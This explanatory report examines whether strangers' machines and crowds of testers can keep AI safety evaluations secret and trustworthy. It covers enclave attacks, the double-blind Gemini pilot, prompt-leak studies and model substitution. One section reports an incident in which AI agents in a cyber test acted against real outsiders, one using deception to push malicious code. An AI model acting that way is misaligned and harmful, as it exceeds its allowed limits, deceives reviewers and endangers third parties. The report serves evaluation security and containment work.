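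The first step is less convincing because it lets a developer audit a compressed copy, deploy the full model and present the copy's score as a good approximation of the full model's. The auditor would first have to show that the two versions behave alike on that test.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype that ran the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, compressed to 4 bits, on Nitro Enclaves. This is Amazon's version of the technology, and it had no access to a graphics card. They sent the prototype 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, summarization and toxic conversations. They compared it with the same compressed model on ordinary processors and a 16-bit version on a graphics card.

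| Setup | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | Accuracy on general knowledge | Toxic answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% | 2.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% | 2.0% |
| No enclave, 8 cores at the same hourly price | $3.01 | 3.54 | 48.6% | 1.7% |
| No enclave, graphics card, 16-bit model | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% | 2.6% |

The enclave cost 2.2 times as much as the same number of ordinary processor cores. It cost about 48 times as much as a graphics card, based on the paper's own prices. The paper's introduction gives this second ratio as 21.7, which matches the ratio between ordinary cores and the graphics card.

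Most of the extra cost therefore came from running without a graphics card, and fairly little came from the enclave. At these rates, the 1,000-question, million-token test would cost $58 and take more than six days. Schnabl and colleagues expected an enclave with a graphics card to reduce the overhead to as little as fivefold.

Anyone who relies on the prototype has to trust Amazon, which supplies the hardware and runs the data center. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on several companies' hardware, so that readers can choose which attestation to believe. This makes the score more reliable, but it also makes the test questions more likely to leak. If an audit uses ten enclaves and each has an independent 5 percent chance of being compromised, the chance that all ten are compromised is negligible, but the chance that at least one leaks the questions is about 40 percent.

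### The double-blind test of Gemini

On August 27, 2026, Google DeepMind and its partners announced the first double-blind evaluations of a proprietary model. In a double-blind evaluation, the developer can't see the questions and the evaluator can't see the weights. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a low-cost model that had been generally available for more than a year.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit led by Miles Brundage, ran the first evaluation with prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had ever processed these prompts, which covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran a second evaluation with its own private prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore. OpenMined,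 the nonprofit that makes PySyft, the software that managed the exchange, describes this order of events in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

The first evaluation ran on a machine in Google's cloud with one Nvidia H100 graphics card and an Intel processor. The processor used TDX, Intel's technology for sealing a whole virtual machine. Google's model and AVERI's prompts entered the enclave through separate encrypted connections.

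An ordinary enclave protects one customer from the company that owns the machine, but a double-blind evaluation also has to protect two customers from each other. Each may have trade secrets in its code as well as its data. Without reading Google's code, AVERI couldn't be sure that the code wouldn't copy the questions and send them out, but Google didn't want to reveal exactly how its model works.

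*Double Blind Evals* proposes letting each side hide parts of its code if a program confirms that the hidden parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data out of the enclave. For example, Google could hide the order in which its model multiplies and adds numbers, and AVERI would still know that the hidden code did only arithmetic.

Once both sides verify the attestation, they upload their code and data. The enclave runs the code only after each side approves what the other submitted, then sends the result to whoever the two sides chose. The party that launched the enclave can switch it off but has no other special power over it.

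AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers from its run, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). It then gave Google a confidential report, and nobody published a safety score. The public learned that two organizations can run such a test, but not how Gemini did on it. AVERI took no payment, although Google DeepMind and other developers let it use their models for free.

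The pilot went well beyond an earlier trial in 2024, when Anthropic and the UK's AI institute used the same approach with the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a public dataset. Neither side had a real secret to protect in that trial.

The stated computing overhead for the Gemini pilot was less than 5 percent, but this figure comes from a 2023 Nvidia article about the H100, and the pilot's report contains no measurement of overhead. According to the report, the main burden was legal agreements and code review. The pilot used only one graphics card, and the next step is to extend the method to the largest models, which need many machines.

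### The developer's own data center

The Gemini pilot fell short of its design in three ways. Rewriting the model with open-source components would have taken too much work, so some of Google's proprietary code ran without inspection or a check against the list of approved functions. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Outsiders also couldn't fully reproduce the operating system, because each build includes a private signing key. Finally, Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

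The uninspected code is probably the most serious of these problems, because inspecting the hidden code was supposed to guarantee that the questions stayed inside. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) state in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The design aims for this, but in the pilot the evaluators had to rely partly on Google's assurance that it was true.

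A critic could also object that Google owned the data center. Enclaves are most useful when the cloud company is neutral and has no reason to conspire with the chipmaker. In the pilot, Google was both the cloud company and the developer, the one party that was not supposed to see the questions. Half of the technical report's 30 authors are also Google employees, and OpenMined lists Google among PySyft's early funders.

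This matters more if the danger is deliberate spying than if it is an accident. The pilot made it much less likely that the questions would end up in training data by accident. It offered weaker protection against a company determined to see them, because Google controlled the building, part of the code and the signing service. However, spying on AVERI or a foreign government's institute would probably involve several employees and risk a scandal, and the company would gain only a set of test prompts.

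Moving the enclave to a neutral data center would largely answer the objection. But Google would then have to trust another company with its weights, which are worth far more than the questions. So developers will probably insist on using their own data centers or hosts they already trust.

The evaluators also had to trust Google about which model they were testing, because the published method doesn't link the weights in the enclave to the model Google's customers use. Attestable Audits would provide that link, but the developer would have to serve its customers from enclaves too.

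### WireTap and TEE.fail

AVERI and Singapore's institute knew whose building the machine was in. A group that sends work to an anonymous operator usually doesn't know that, and the operator may be able to open the machine.

Two attacks published in autumn 2025 showed how much this matters. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reviews both. (A TEE, or trusted execution environment, is a secure enclave.) The paper's author works at Ritual, which is building a blockchain network with enclaves and so has reason to want them to succeed.

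WireTap, published in September 2025, attacked SGX, an older Intel enclave design. Using less than $1,000 of equipment, the researchers obtained a signing key in less than 45 minutes and used it to forge attestations that Intel's verification software accepted. They demonstrated the attack against four blockchain networks. They joined a test version of one, Secret Network, with a forged attestation and received a secret that the network gives only to trusted members.

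TEE.fail followed in October and extended the attack to TDX, the technology the Gemini pilot later used. The new attack cost about the same and took about 15 minutes. The researchers forged an attestation with nonsensical software hashes, and it still passed Intel's checks at the highest level of trust.

In the 1,000-question test, a forged attestation would let an operator pass off an ordinary computer as an enclave. The research group's checks would all pass, so it would encrypt its questions for a machine that the operator could read. The operator could then copy the questions, run any model and report any score. A developer willing to pay a $1 million bribe could easily afford the equipment.

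Sending the test to several operators would help expose a false score, but it would also make the questions more likely to leak, since each extra operator might have broken into the hardware.

Intel and AMD both say that physical attacks of this kind are outside the scope of their enclaves' protection. Intel can't fix the weakness with a software update, and AMD doesn't plan to release one, so affected machines will stay vulnerable for as long as people use them. Excluding physical attacks is reasonable for a bank that rents servers in a guarded building, but an evaluator using an unknown operator's server needs protection from them because the operator may be the attacker.

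Researchers continue to find such attacks. *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (The Hacker News, September 2026) reported one that affects both of Intel's designs as well as AMD's. The attack also requires control of the server.

Some descriptions of enclaves still do not reflect these findings. *Double Blind Evals*, published ten months after TEE.fail, states that a cloud provider could not recover an enclave's data even by physically inspecting the memory. It does acknowledge that the system fails if a chip's secrets leak, which happened in the 2025 attacks.

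Sources also disagree about Amazon's Nitro. Schnabl and colleagues write that its encrypted memory keeps out physical attackers, but *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* says it has no memory encryption and doesn't protect against an Amazon insider with physical access. An anonymous operator couldn't exploit a lack of encryption at home, because only Amazon can issue a Nitro attestation.

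### Signing for physical custody

WireTap recommends "not allowing arbitrary entities to join as trusted nodes" and says networks should require permission as well as a valid attestation. Every network that published a response to the two attacks either already screened its operators by some means other than attestation or began to do so.

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* argues for a middle course of supplementing hardware attestation with a signed statement from somebody who takes responsibility for the machine's physical security. An ordinary Intel attestation identifies the chip and the software but does not show where the machine is or who can touch it, so a server at a hosting company and a server in an attacker's garage can produce attestations that look the same.

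Intel's version is called Platform Ownership Endorsement. Every Intel attestation contains an identifier for the physical machine, and the company that controls the machine would sign this identifier. If an attacker stole the machine's keys, the company could reset the machine, which would give it a new identifier and make the old endorsement useless. Any hosting company could take part, so evaluators wouldn't depend on the few largest clouds. But Intel had not released the necessary tools when the essay appeared, and AMD had announced nothing similar.

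Proof of Cloud is a separate effort by several blockchain projects. Human witnesses confirm that a particular provider controls a particular machine, so the provider doesn't have to sign anything. This is slow because someone has to check each processor. The organizers also plan automated checks and continuous monitoring, but neither was in use when the essay appeared, and the public register was not yet searchable.

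Either method would let an evaluator accept work from an anonymous person renting a machine in a known data center, though the evaluator would have to trust the data center. Secret Network already does something similar. Machines in Microsoft's cloud can join without individual approval because Microsoft's signature shows where they are, while other machines need approval.

An endorsement identifies a company that is supposed to prevent tampering and has a reputation to lose, but it does not show that nobody has tampered with the machine. *Double Blind Evals* lists Google's signing service as a weakness of the Gemini pilot, but by the same reasoning, Google's signature is also evidence that the machine was in a guarded building.

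Networks that depend on endorsements may be less decentralized than they look. A thousand anonymous operators who all rent from the same three American cloud companies still rely on those companies, all of which develop AI models themselves. According to the essay, a government could also legally compel a cloud company, and possibly a chipmaker, to help it reach data in an enclave. The chipmaker scenario is speculative, but a national institute might well worry about it before testing sensitive questions in another country's data center.

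One reader asked whether the essay's message was simply that enclaves don't work and people should trust the big clouds. The author replied that the clouds solve the physical custody problem for now, but conceded that the danger from governments remains.

Better hardware could eventually remove the need for endorsements. Researchers are working on chips that regenerate their key from tiny physical variations in the silicon. An attacker who probed the chip would probably destroy those variations. One of these projects will take four years, and a complete new enclave design is still being planned. Another project, Darkbloom, runs models on people's Apple computers, but it relies on the operating system to keep the owner out and has a central coordinator.

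### The breaches at Phala and NEAR AI

Two breaches in November 2026 showed that attackers can access data from an enclave service without touching the hardware. Phala and NEAR AI sell access to open-weight models running in enclaves and promise customers that nobody else can read their prompts.

Phala's problem came to light after researchers planted fake secrets in prompts and watched for anyone who used them. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many AI providers, then dropped three of them, according to *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (The Hacker News, 2026). Phala was apparently one of the three, according to *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026). OpenRouter had been sending Phala 40 to 75 billion tokens a day, most of Phala's traffic, and sent none after November 11.

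The breached Phala server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the enclave's protection. The attacker also had to break into a monitoring dashboard outside the enclave. Miller concludes that the enclave should have stopped the attack if Phala had used it properly. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had already reported similar cases in which customers' requests passed through software that Phala had left in this mode.

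NEAR AI's enclave was switched on, but an attacker used a flaw in SGLang, the open-source program running language models inside it, to run code on one of the company's servers. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) says that on November 8 the attacker could have watched requests as the server processed them, including those in confidential mode. The attacker also downloaded account details for about 100 users and data from 18 AI agents that were running outside any enclave.

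NEAR AI's report attributes the breach to SGLang, but Miller also points to two mistakes by the company. SGLang's administrative functions are supposed to require a password, and NEAR AI had never set one. Its own proxy, the program that receives outside requests, had a flaw that let the attacker reach those functions.

Attestation could not have prevented this breach, because it identifies the software an enclave has loaded, and the approved software was unsafe. NEAR AI acknowledged that confidential computing protects data from the machine's operator but not from a vulnerability in the software inside the enclave.

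A decentralized network of enclaves could make such a flaw more damaging. If the network admits only machines with the same approved hashes, they all run the same software and share its flaws. An attacker who finds one flaw could use it against every machine, however many people own them.

### What volunteer reviewers caught and missed

Publishing the software gives outsiders a chance to find flaws before attackers do. teemoon, a company that makes an app for NEAR AI's service, had reviewed every version of NEAR AI's server software since July. In August, it noted that SGLang's administrative functions required no password, and in September it added that only the proxy kept outside requests from reaching them.

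teemoon missed the two steps that turned this into a breach, which were an administrative function that could run an attacker's code and the flaw in the proxy. By its own account, its audits "recorded the open door and missed both steps of the chain".

Reviewers did worse with Venice, a service that resells access to models running in enclaves and promises end-to-end encryption. A researcher known as KTibow found that Venice's server could replace the key that the enclave uses to encrypt its answers, so a dishonest employee or anyone who broke into the server could substitute their own key and read the answers. In four reviews of the same code since March, one of them by Miller, volunteers had missed the problem.

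Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software behind these services, a 2025 review of dstack, which all three use in some form. He also found no private inference provider offering rewards for reporting flaws in it. This makes the volunteers' record less surprising. They found real problems, but nobody was responsible for pursuing each warning until it was resolved or making the company respond.

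An evaluation enclave could be less exposed to these failures than a commercial service, which accepts requests from the public all day and changes its software often. The 1,000-question test needs only one model, one fixed program and one encrypted upload, and the enclave can shut down as soon as it has returned the score. With an open-weight model, the research group could remove every administrative function and publish all the code for review before sending any questions, but it would still need to know who could physically open the machine.

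## Can strangers' machines keep tests secret and dangerous experiments contained?

Evaluators cannot rely on strangers' machines to keep a test secret or contain a dangerous experiment. An operator can copy the questions without changing the answers, and a machine's owner controls its internet connection and whether it is shut down. Strangers' machines become more useful once the questions no longer have to stay secret, so some proposals call for sealing a test first and publishing it later.

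### Why extra operators help accuracy and hurt secrecy

Adding operators makes it more likely that at least one is honest and can expose a false result, but also that at least one is dishonest and can leak a secret. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes this conflict in networks of secure enclaves, but the conflict exists in any network that sends the same secret to several machines.

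Suppose operators act independently, and each has a 20 percent chance of returning a false score and a 2 percent chance of leaking the questions.

| Operators who each run the whole test | Chance that all return a false score | Chance that at least one leaks the questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 6% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 18% |
| 50 | Practically zero | 64% |

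An attacker with many identities gains more from this than the table shows. In the earlier example, a developer with 25 of a network's 125 identities would almost never hold all seven seats on a panel, but it would hold at least one on 80 percent of panels, and one seat is enough to read every question.

Leaks are also harder to notice and repair than false scores. A research group that doubts a score can rerun the test, but it can't make leaked questions secret again.

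The group can limit the damage from a leak by giving each of ten operators a different 100 questions. The chance of a leak would still be 18 percent, but the group would lose 20 questions on average instead of 183. However, only one operator would answer each question, so the group couldn't compare answers. It would have to check them with a mathematical proof or by rerunning the questions itself.

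Secure multi-party computation goes further by giving each machine only a scrambled share of the data. The machines compute the answer together without any of them seeing the question. This slows the work and creates a lot of network traffic, which is a particular problem for machines scattered around the world.

### How a leaked question changes a score

A developer can train its next model on leaked test questions, either deliberately or by collecting them along with other text. In the running example, the model complies with 80 of 1,000 dangerous requests. If 300 of those requests leaked and a new version learned to refuse only those, it would comply with about 56 and appear 30 percent safer, even though it would be no safer on other requests.

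Models have often learned the contents of supposedly unseen tests. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) report in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* that every major language model they had tested had learned in detail the contents of standard test sets from Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming problems, partly because leading models could reproduce some of the reference solutions.

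Even a partial leak of test data can help those being tested. In a Kaggle competition on predicting earthquakes, a few teams found a research paper that described the hidden test data with some summary statistics and a graph, and they used it to their advantage.

Repeated use doesn't always spoil a public test. Sculley and colleagues cite research showing that models ranked in nearly the same order on new pictures as on ImageNet, a picture-recognition benchmark that thousands of papers had reused. But those models learned from a fixed set of pictures that excluded the test, whereas language models learn from huge amounts of text that may include it.

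Sculley and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat a test as leaked as soon as anyone shares it online or sends it to a model over a network. By that standard, the 1,000 questions would count as leaked once they reached the first stranger's machine. The rule is strict but sensible for a test that must stay secret for years.

Some evaluators keep their most valuable questions off developers' services. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) gives the example of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark with two levels of secrecy. OpenAI's o3 model took only the "semi-private" test, because the more secret set would have had to pass through OpenAI's own service.

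### Model weights and hazardous material

Closed models' weights need even stricter protection than test questions, because a developer can't take back stolen weights the way a research group can replace leaked questions. If a developer sent its model to ten operators, each with the same 2 percent risk, it would face an 18 percent chance of having the entire model stolen. Bucknall and colleagues write that evaluators often need a version without safeguards to measure a model's full capabilities. Theft of that version would probably do the most harm.

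Open-weight models avoid this problem, but tests of dangerous knowledge create another. Bucknall and colleagues point out that questions in fields such as cybersecurity may contain sensitive information. The answers can also be hazardous, especially once an expert has marked which are correct. A group can reduce the danger by sending out only the questions and grading the answers on its own computers, but the operator still sees every question and answer.

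### Moore's two million baited prompts

*Three breaches, endless leaks*, published in November 2026 by HD Moore of the security company Dragos, reported three breaches, stolen prompts and ignored privacy settings. These findings are unusually direct evidence of how badly some AI providers protect their customers' prompts.

*Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) describes how a research team sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services from July to November. Each prompt went to only one provider and contained bait that existed nowhere else, such as a key to an empty Amazon cloud account, a password or a web address. The team controlled the systems that the bait led to, so if anyone used it, the researchers knew which provider's prompt had leaked.

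Attackers had broken into at least three providers. None of the three knew until the researchers told them, and the earliest break-in dated from mid-July, according to KIberblick's *Dragos* (2026). *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026) reports that at one provider the attackers captured every request the researchers sent during several short periods, and that somebody tried some of the keys within hours.

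The same account describes other leaks that required no break-in. They occurred in a market where the cheapest seller takes each request, which is the part of the study that most resembles a permissionless compute network. Sellers could read customers' prompts in their request logs and keep them. The sellers whom the researchers traced appeared to be individuals on home internet connections, and they tried to log in to the researchers' test servers.

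Privacy settings gave limited protection. Customers can ask for zero data retention, under which the provider shouldn't routinely store prompts and answers after processing them. At two of the breached providers, attackers still captured some requests sent under this setting. One Chinese AI laboratory's system extracted web addresses from more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those sent with a setting against data collection or retention.

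MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, responded to OpenRouter's findings on November 24, saying its security monitoring had extracted web addresses from some requests and automatically visited some of them. MiniMax switched this off on the affected routes and deleted the recorded addresses. Apart from those visits, it found no sign that prompts or answers had reached anyone else.

OpenRouter offers models from more than 80 providers (Rašić, 2026, *OpenRouter and AI supply chain (in)security*). It announced its response on November 22. According to OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), the company removed three providers, withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 model services and notified customers who might be affected. It is also adapting Moore's method for regular use and checking whether providers forward requests to other companies.

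By December 1, OpenRouter had not named the three removed providers, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). Phala was apparently one of them. The three may not be the ones that attackers had breached.

The study probably missed many leaks because it could detect only people who used the bait, and someone who copied safety questions for training would have no reason to try a cloud password. An evaluator could instead give each operator a slightly different version of a few questions and later check which version a new model was trained on. This might identify the source of a leak, but only after the questions had leaked, and answers to those questions would no longer be directly comparable across operators.

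Another experiment suggests that a 2 percent leak rate is not especially pessimistic. Researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara, tested 428 services that relay requests to AI models, and 17 (about 4 percent) accessed cloud credentials the researchers had planted, according to Live Bitcoin News. At that rate, the chance that at least one of ten operators leaks would be about one in three. Nine of the services inserted malicious code, and two of those did so only under certain conditions, to avoid detection. An operator using the same tactic could behave well in a trial run and cheat in the real one.

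Many of the providers in Moore's study were identifiable businesses, so knowing who runs a machine doesn't make it secure. But knowing the operators' names allowed Moore to warn the breached companies and OpenRouter to remove some of them. Removing an anonymous operator achieves much less, because the same person can return with a new key.

### When agents act outside the test

Tests of AI agents raise a different problem, because an agent can use tools and take actions that affect people outside the test. Evaluators try to contain the agent by running it in a sandbox, an isolated environment such as a virtual machine. They can also restrict its network access, watch what it does and keep a way to stop it. Containment matters most when evaluators have switched off some of the model's safeguards to find out what it can do.

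Even a specialist government body can fail to contain dangerous experiments. In the summer of 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times on seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents acted against real people and organizations outside the test, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026). In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used deception to win approval for it, but a human reviewer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

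AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one run. AISI warns that it can't yet say how likely such behavior is in other conditions, or to what extent the agents believed they were in a fictional test.

The agents reached the internet through access AISI had given them for downloading tools, not by breaking out of their sandbox. AISI had also disabled the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made it appear to the agent that the task could not be solved within its limits. Some agents also crossed those limits when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

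The behavior began on July 25, but AISI didn't notice it until July 28, when its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic. Staff then stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. In AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on October 1, it announced that it could resume most evaluation work after making three changes:

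- It tightened controls on internet access, which staff now have to justify instead of granting by default.
- It introduced monitoring during each run, designed to flag or block actions outside the task.
- It reassessed how it designs tests, on the assumption that a capable model may try to exceed its task. This includes checking that the model can solve the task in the intended way.

### Which controls a stranger could apply

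An unknown operator could apply all of these controls, but a research group would have little way to verify this. *Securing AI testing environments*, which the Australian government published in November 2026, recommends further precautions, such as short-lived credentials and emergency shutdown drills. It also warns against relying only on instructions to the model or on the model's built-in safeguards.

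| Control | What the research group can do | What depends on the operator |
|---|---|---|
| A solvable task with clear limits | Check the task before sending it | Running the task unchanged |
| Short-lived credentials | Issue them and cancel them | Protecting them while they work |
| Restricted internet access | Put restrictions in the test software | The machine's real connection |
| Monitoring during the run | Watch the data that the operator sends | Sending complete and accurate data |
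| Emergency shutdown | Send a stop command | Stopping every copy |
| Investigation afterwards | Ask for records and warn those affected | Keeping the records and handing them over |

A secure enclave could help by attesting that the approved network restrictions are in place. But an operator with physical access may be able to forge the attestation, and nobody else can disconnect the machine if something goes wrong.

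An honest volunteer also has good reason to refuse such a job, because if an agent attacked someone, the attack would come from the volunteer's own internet connection. AISI could stop every run quickly because it controlled all the machines, but stopping an experiment on a thousand strangers' machines would require a thousand people to notice a message to stop and act on it.

Strangers could reasonably run tests in which a model only answers harmless questions in text. Tests of agents that might harm outsiders need an operator that can show how it contains them and will take responsibility for mistakes. These tests would give an agent tools, a difficult goal and many repeated runs, and the owner of a stranger's machine may not know how to supervise them. Anyone can already run an open-weight agent without safeguards, so withholding the tests from strangers doesn't prevent misuse, but it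 does avoid adding these risks.

### Sealing a test and publishing it later

A research group can let strangers check a test without trusting them to keep it secret, provided that it can eventually publish the questions. It would work as follows:

1. The group combines the questions, code and scoring rule with a long random number and publishes a hash of the result. The random number prevents outsiders from guessing a question and using the hash to confirm the guess.
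2. It tests the model on its own machines and publishes the score.
3. Later, it publishes the questions, the random number and the model's answers. Anyone can confirm that the hash matches, then rerun the test if the model is open-weight.

PeerBench follows a similar plan. The hash prevents the group from secretly replacing questions that gave an unwelcome result. It doesn't protect the questions from theft before publication or show whether the group sealed several tests and published only one.

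The main cost of publishing a test is replacing it, because any later model may have trained on it. If an expert earning $60 an hour needs half an hour to write each question, replacing 1,000 questions costs $30,000, far more than running the test.

Publishing only a sample reveals far fewer questions. The group can seal each question and answer separately, then let an outsider choose 100 at random for publication. If someone had faked 40 of the 1,000 answers, the sample would contain at least one fake about 99 percent of the time. The group would still have 900 secret questions for the next model.

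The group could also divide the questions into ten batches and publish one batch after each test, but each score would be less precise. For a model that complies with 8 percent of requests, the margin of error would rise from about 1.7 percentage points with all 1,000 questions to about 5.3 with a batch of 100.

Sculley and colleagues would give up exact repetition if necessary to keep tests new to the model. They recommend repeating the procedure for creating tests instead of reusing the same questions. They favor competitions in which independent teams work on a new task during the same limited period. They did this work at Kaggle, whose business is running such competitions. A second test with new questions could show whether a finding holds up, but not whether the first score was obtained honestly.

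Some questions are too dangerous ever to publish. For a test of knowledge about biological weapons, the group could unseal the questions only for a few approved institutions, and everyone else would have to trust those institutions' reports.

### Tang's public replay

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, has proposed extending delayed checking to closed models. Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, describes three steps:

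1. The developer publishes a hash with every version of the model that it releases, and runs the model on software that gives repeatable results.
2. A secure enclave records the developer's safety tests, including complete transcripts and hashes of the inputs.
3. The developer places an exact copy of the released model in escrow, with a release schedule fixed in advance. Once the copy is public, anyone can replay the tests and compare the results.

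The release could happen, for example, once publicly available models pose a greater risk than the old model in every tracked category. Many strangers could then rerun its tests without being able to leak anything new. Until then, zero-knowledge proofs could show that the sealed model produced particular answers.

Public replay could deter a developer from faking results, but it may expose a false safety score only years after people have relied on it. The developer must also eventually give up exclusive control of the old model, and until then, whoever holds the escrowed copy could leak the weights. Somebody has to decide when public models are strong enough for the old one to be released, and the developer has an interest in delaying that decision. Publishing the transcripts would also reveal the test questions, so they could no longer be used in secret tests.

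### Keeping the data at named institutions

MedPerf, a system for testing medical AI, keeps patient data away from strangers by sending the model to hospitals, which run it on their own patients' records and return only the results. Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues, who described MedPerf in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023, reported a trial that tested 41 models on brain tumor scans at 32 sites on six continents.

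Federated testing could suit dangerous-capability tests of open-weight models. For example, ten biology institutes could each write 100 questions, use them to test the same model on their own computers, and publish only the scores. None would see the others' questions, so a leak at one institute would expose a tenth of the test.

The institutes would have to agree on settings and grading, and each would need suitable computers and staff. Outsiders couldn't rerun the tests, but an inspector could visit and rerun a sample of them on site. A false score from one institute would be hard to spot, because an unusual score might only mean that its questions were easier or harder than the others'. The developer of a closed model would also have a secrecy problem, because ten institutes would hold the model's weights instead of one.

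## Can many independent testers reach a sound verdict on a closed model?

Many independent testers can reach a sound verdict on a closed model if most of them are honest and the model clearly passes or fails. They are much less reliable in borderline cases, and they must first confirm that they are testing the right model. Members of such a network contribute accounts, questions and knowledge of their own communities instead of computing power.

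### What a crowd adds

A provider could cheat on an outside test if it recognized the questions. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how a provider could compare each prompt with known benchmark questions, then send matches to the genuine model and all other prompts to a cheaper one. A developer could use the same method to send suspected safety tests to a more cautious model.

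Spreading a test over many people makes it harder to recognize. If 50 testers split 1,000 questions and each sends 20 over several weeks, mixed in with their normal requests, no single account stands out. This works better for questions that look like ordinary traffic, such as a job application or a medical question, than for a request for help with a poison, which is conspicuous whoever sends it.

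A crowd of testers can also cover groups and languages that one organization would miss. Biswas and colleagues point out that hospitals, employers and civil-society groups have realistic test questions about the people they serve, but often can't share them because the records are private.

More testers also make the result more precise. Suppose a model flags 20 percent of comments about one religion as toxic and 40 percent of comments about another. A tester with 100 comments about each would measure this gap with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Twenty such testers together would reduce the margin to about 3 points.

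### Testers who reach the wrong model

People who pay for access to a closed model don't always get that model. In *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to closed models, including in countries where the developers don't offer it. They found 17 such services in the code of 187 research papers.

They then tested eight models at each of three services. In 11 of the 24 cases, the answers matched a different model's "fingerprint", or characteristic way of responding. In three more, the answers were unusually far from the official model's. At two of the services, the model sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

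Such differences could easily change a verdict. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84 percent on a set of medical exam questions through Google's own service, but about 37 percent through the resellers. It also looked safer through the resellers, with a harmfulness score of less than 0.70 under one attack designed to bypass its safeguards, compared with 0.90 through Google. The fingerprint check had correctly identified the model at all three services, so passing it does not guarantee the same behavior.

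A network that pays people to query closed models could run into this problem often. An operator could buy cheap access from a reseller and keep the difference. Members in countries without official access may have to use resellers, and the test may particularly need speakers of their languages.

Zhang and colleagues tested only three of the 17 services in depth, and a fingerprint match is evidence of a substitute but not proof. When they tried the fingerprint check on services they had set up themselves, it wrongly flagged 3 percent of honest cases and missed 5 percent of substitutes. They studied resellers, so their results don't show whether developers swap models on their own services.

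Companies that host open-weight models have altered them too. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared 31 commercial versions of Llama models with the weights Meta published. The answers from 11 of them differed by more than chance would explain. Each comparison cost less than $1.

### Detecting a substitute from its answers

Black-box tests can usually detect a completely different model, but they often miss slight changes. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell a model's answers from those of a compressed copy. The classifiers were right about half the time, no better than guessing.

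A provider can also make a substitute harder to detect by using it for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026) presents a test for this. The tester runs the claimed model on each answer and measures how surprising the words would be coming from that model. Honest providers use different settings, which can make all the answers somewhat more or less surprising, so the method first adjusts for any overall shift. It then counts the answers that are still very unusual.

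With 200 requests, costing less than 16 cents, *API-TAIL* looked for providers that used a substitute model for 10 percent of their answers. It caught them at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 test cases, and its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9 percent for each of 26 honest services. Two older methods, one adapted from Gao and colleagues, caught none of the swaps in the settings where the researchers compared them. But *API-TAIL* never caught a 10 percent swap in one case where the substitute was the model's previous release, served from the developer's own platform.

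Outsiders can't use this test on a closed model because it requires the weights. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, instead ask a service for random numbers or strings, because each language model deviates from randomness in its own way. When a provider used a different model for 30 percent of its answers, the method detected the substitution 85 percent of the time on average, with false alarms in 1.7 percent of cases where there was no substitution. These figures cover only pairs of models that differed enough to qualify for inclusion.

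The method still needs a trusted copy of the genuine model for comparison. A tester who suspects a reseller can use the developer's official service, but no outsider has an independent copy for checking the developer. A difference also doesn't prove dishonesty. Using the method, the researchers found differences in 14 of 15 pairs of providers that offered the same model, and they attribute these differences to compression and software.

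A crowd of testers can partly solve this problem by comparing the developer's service across time and accounts. Gao and colleagues note that a tester can compare a service's answers with its earlier ones. Testers in different countries could also send the same prompts on the same day to see whether some accounts get a different model. These comparisons could reveal unannounced updates and unequal treatment, but not a substitute model that everyone has received from the start.

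### Pooling counts in AUDITOPUS

Testers who reach the right model still have to combine their results, ideally without sharing private questions. AUDITOPUS, published in October 2026, does this for audits that test whether a model treats two groups differently.

It measures demographic parity, the difference between the rates at which two groups receive a positive decision. "Positive" just means a "yes" output, such as flagging a comment as toxic. If the model flags 20 percent of comments about group A and 44 percent of comments about group B, the gap is 0.20 − 0.44 = −0.24. Biswas and colleagues count a model as fair if the gap is between −0.05 and 0.05, a range they call the fair band.

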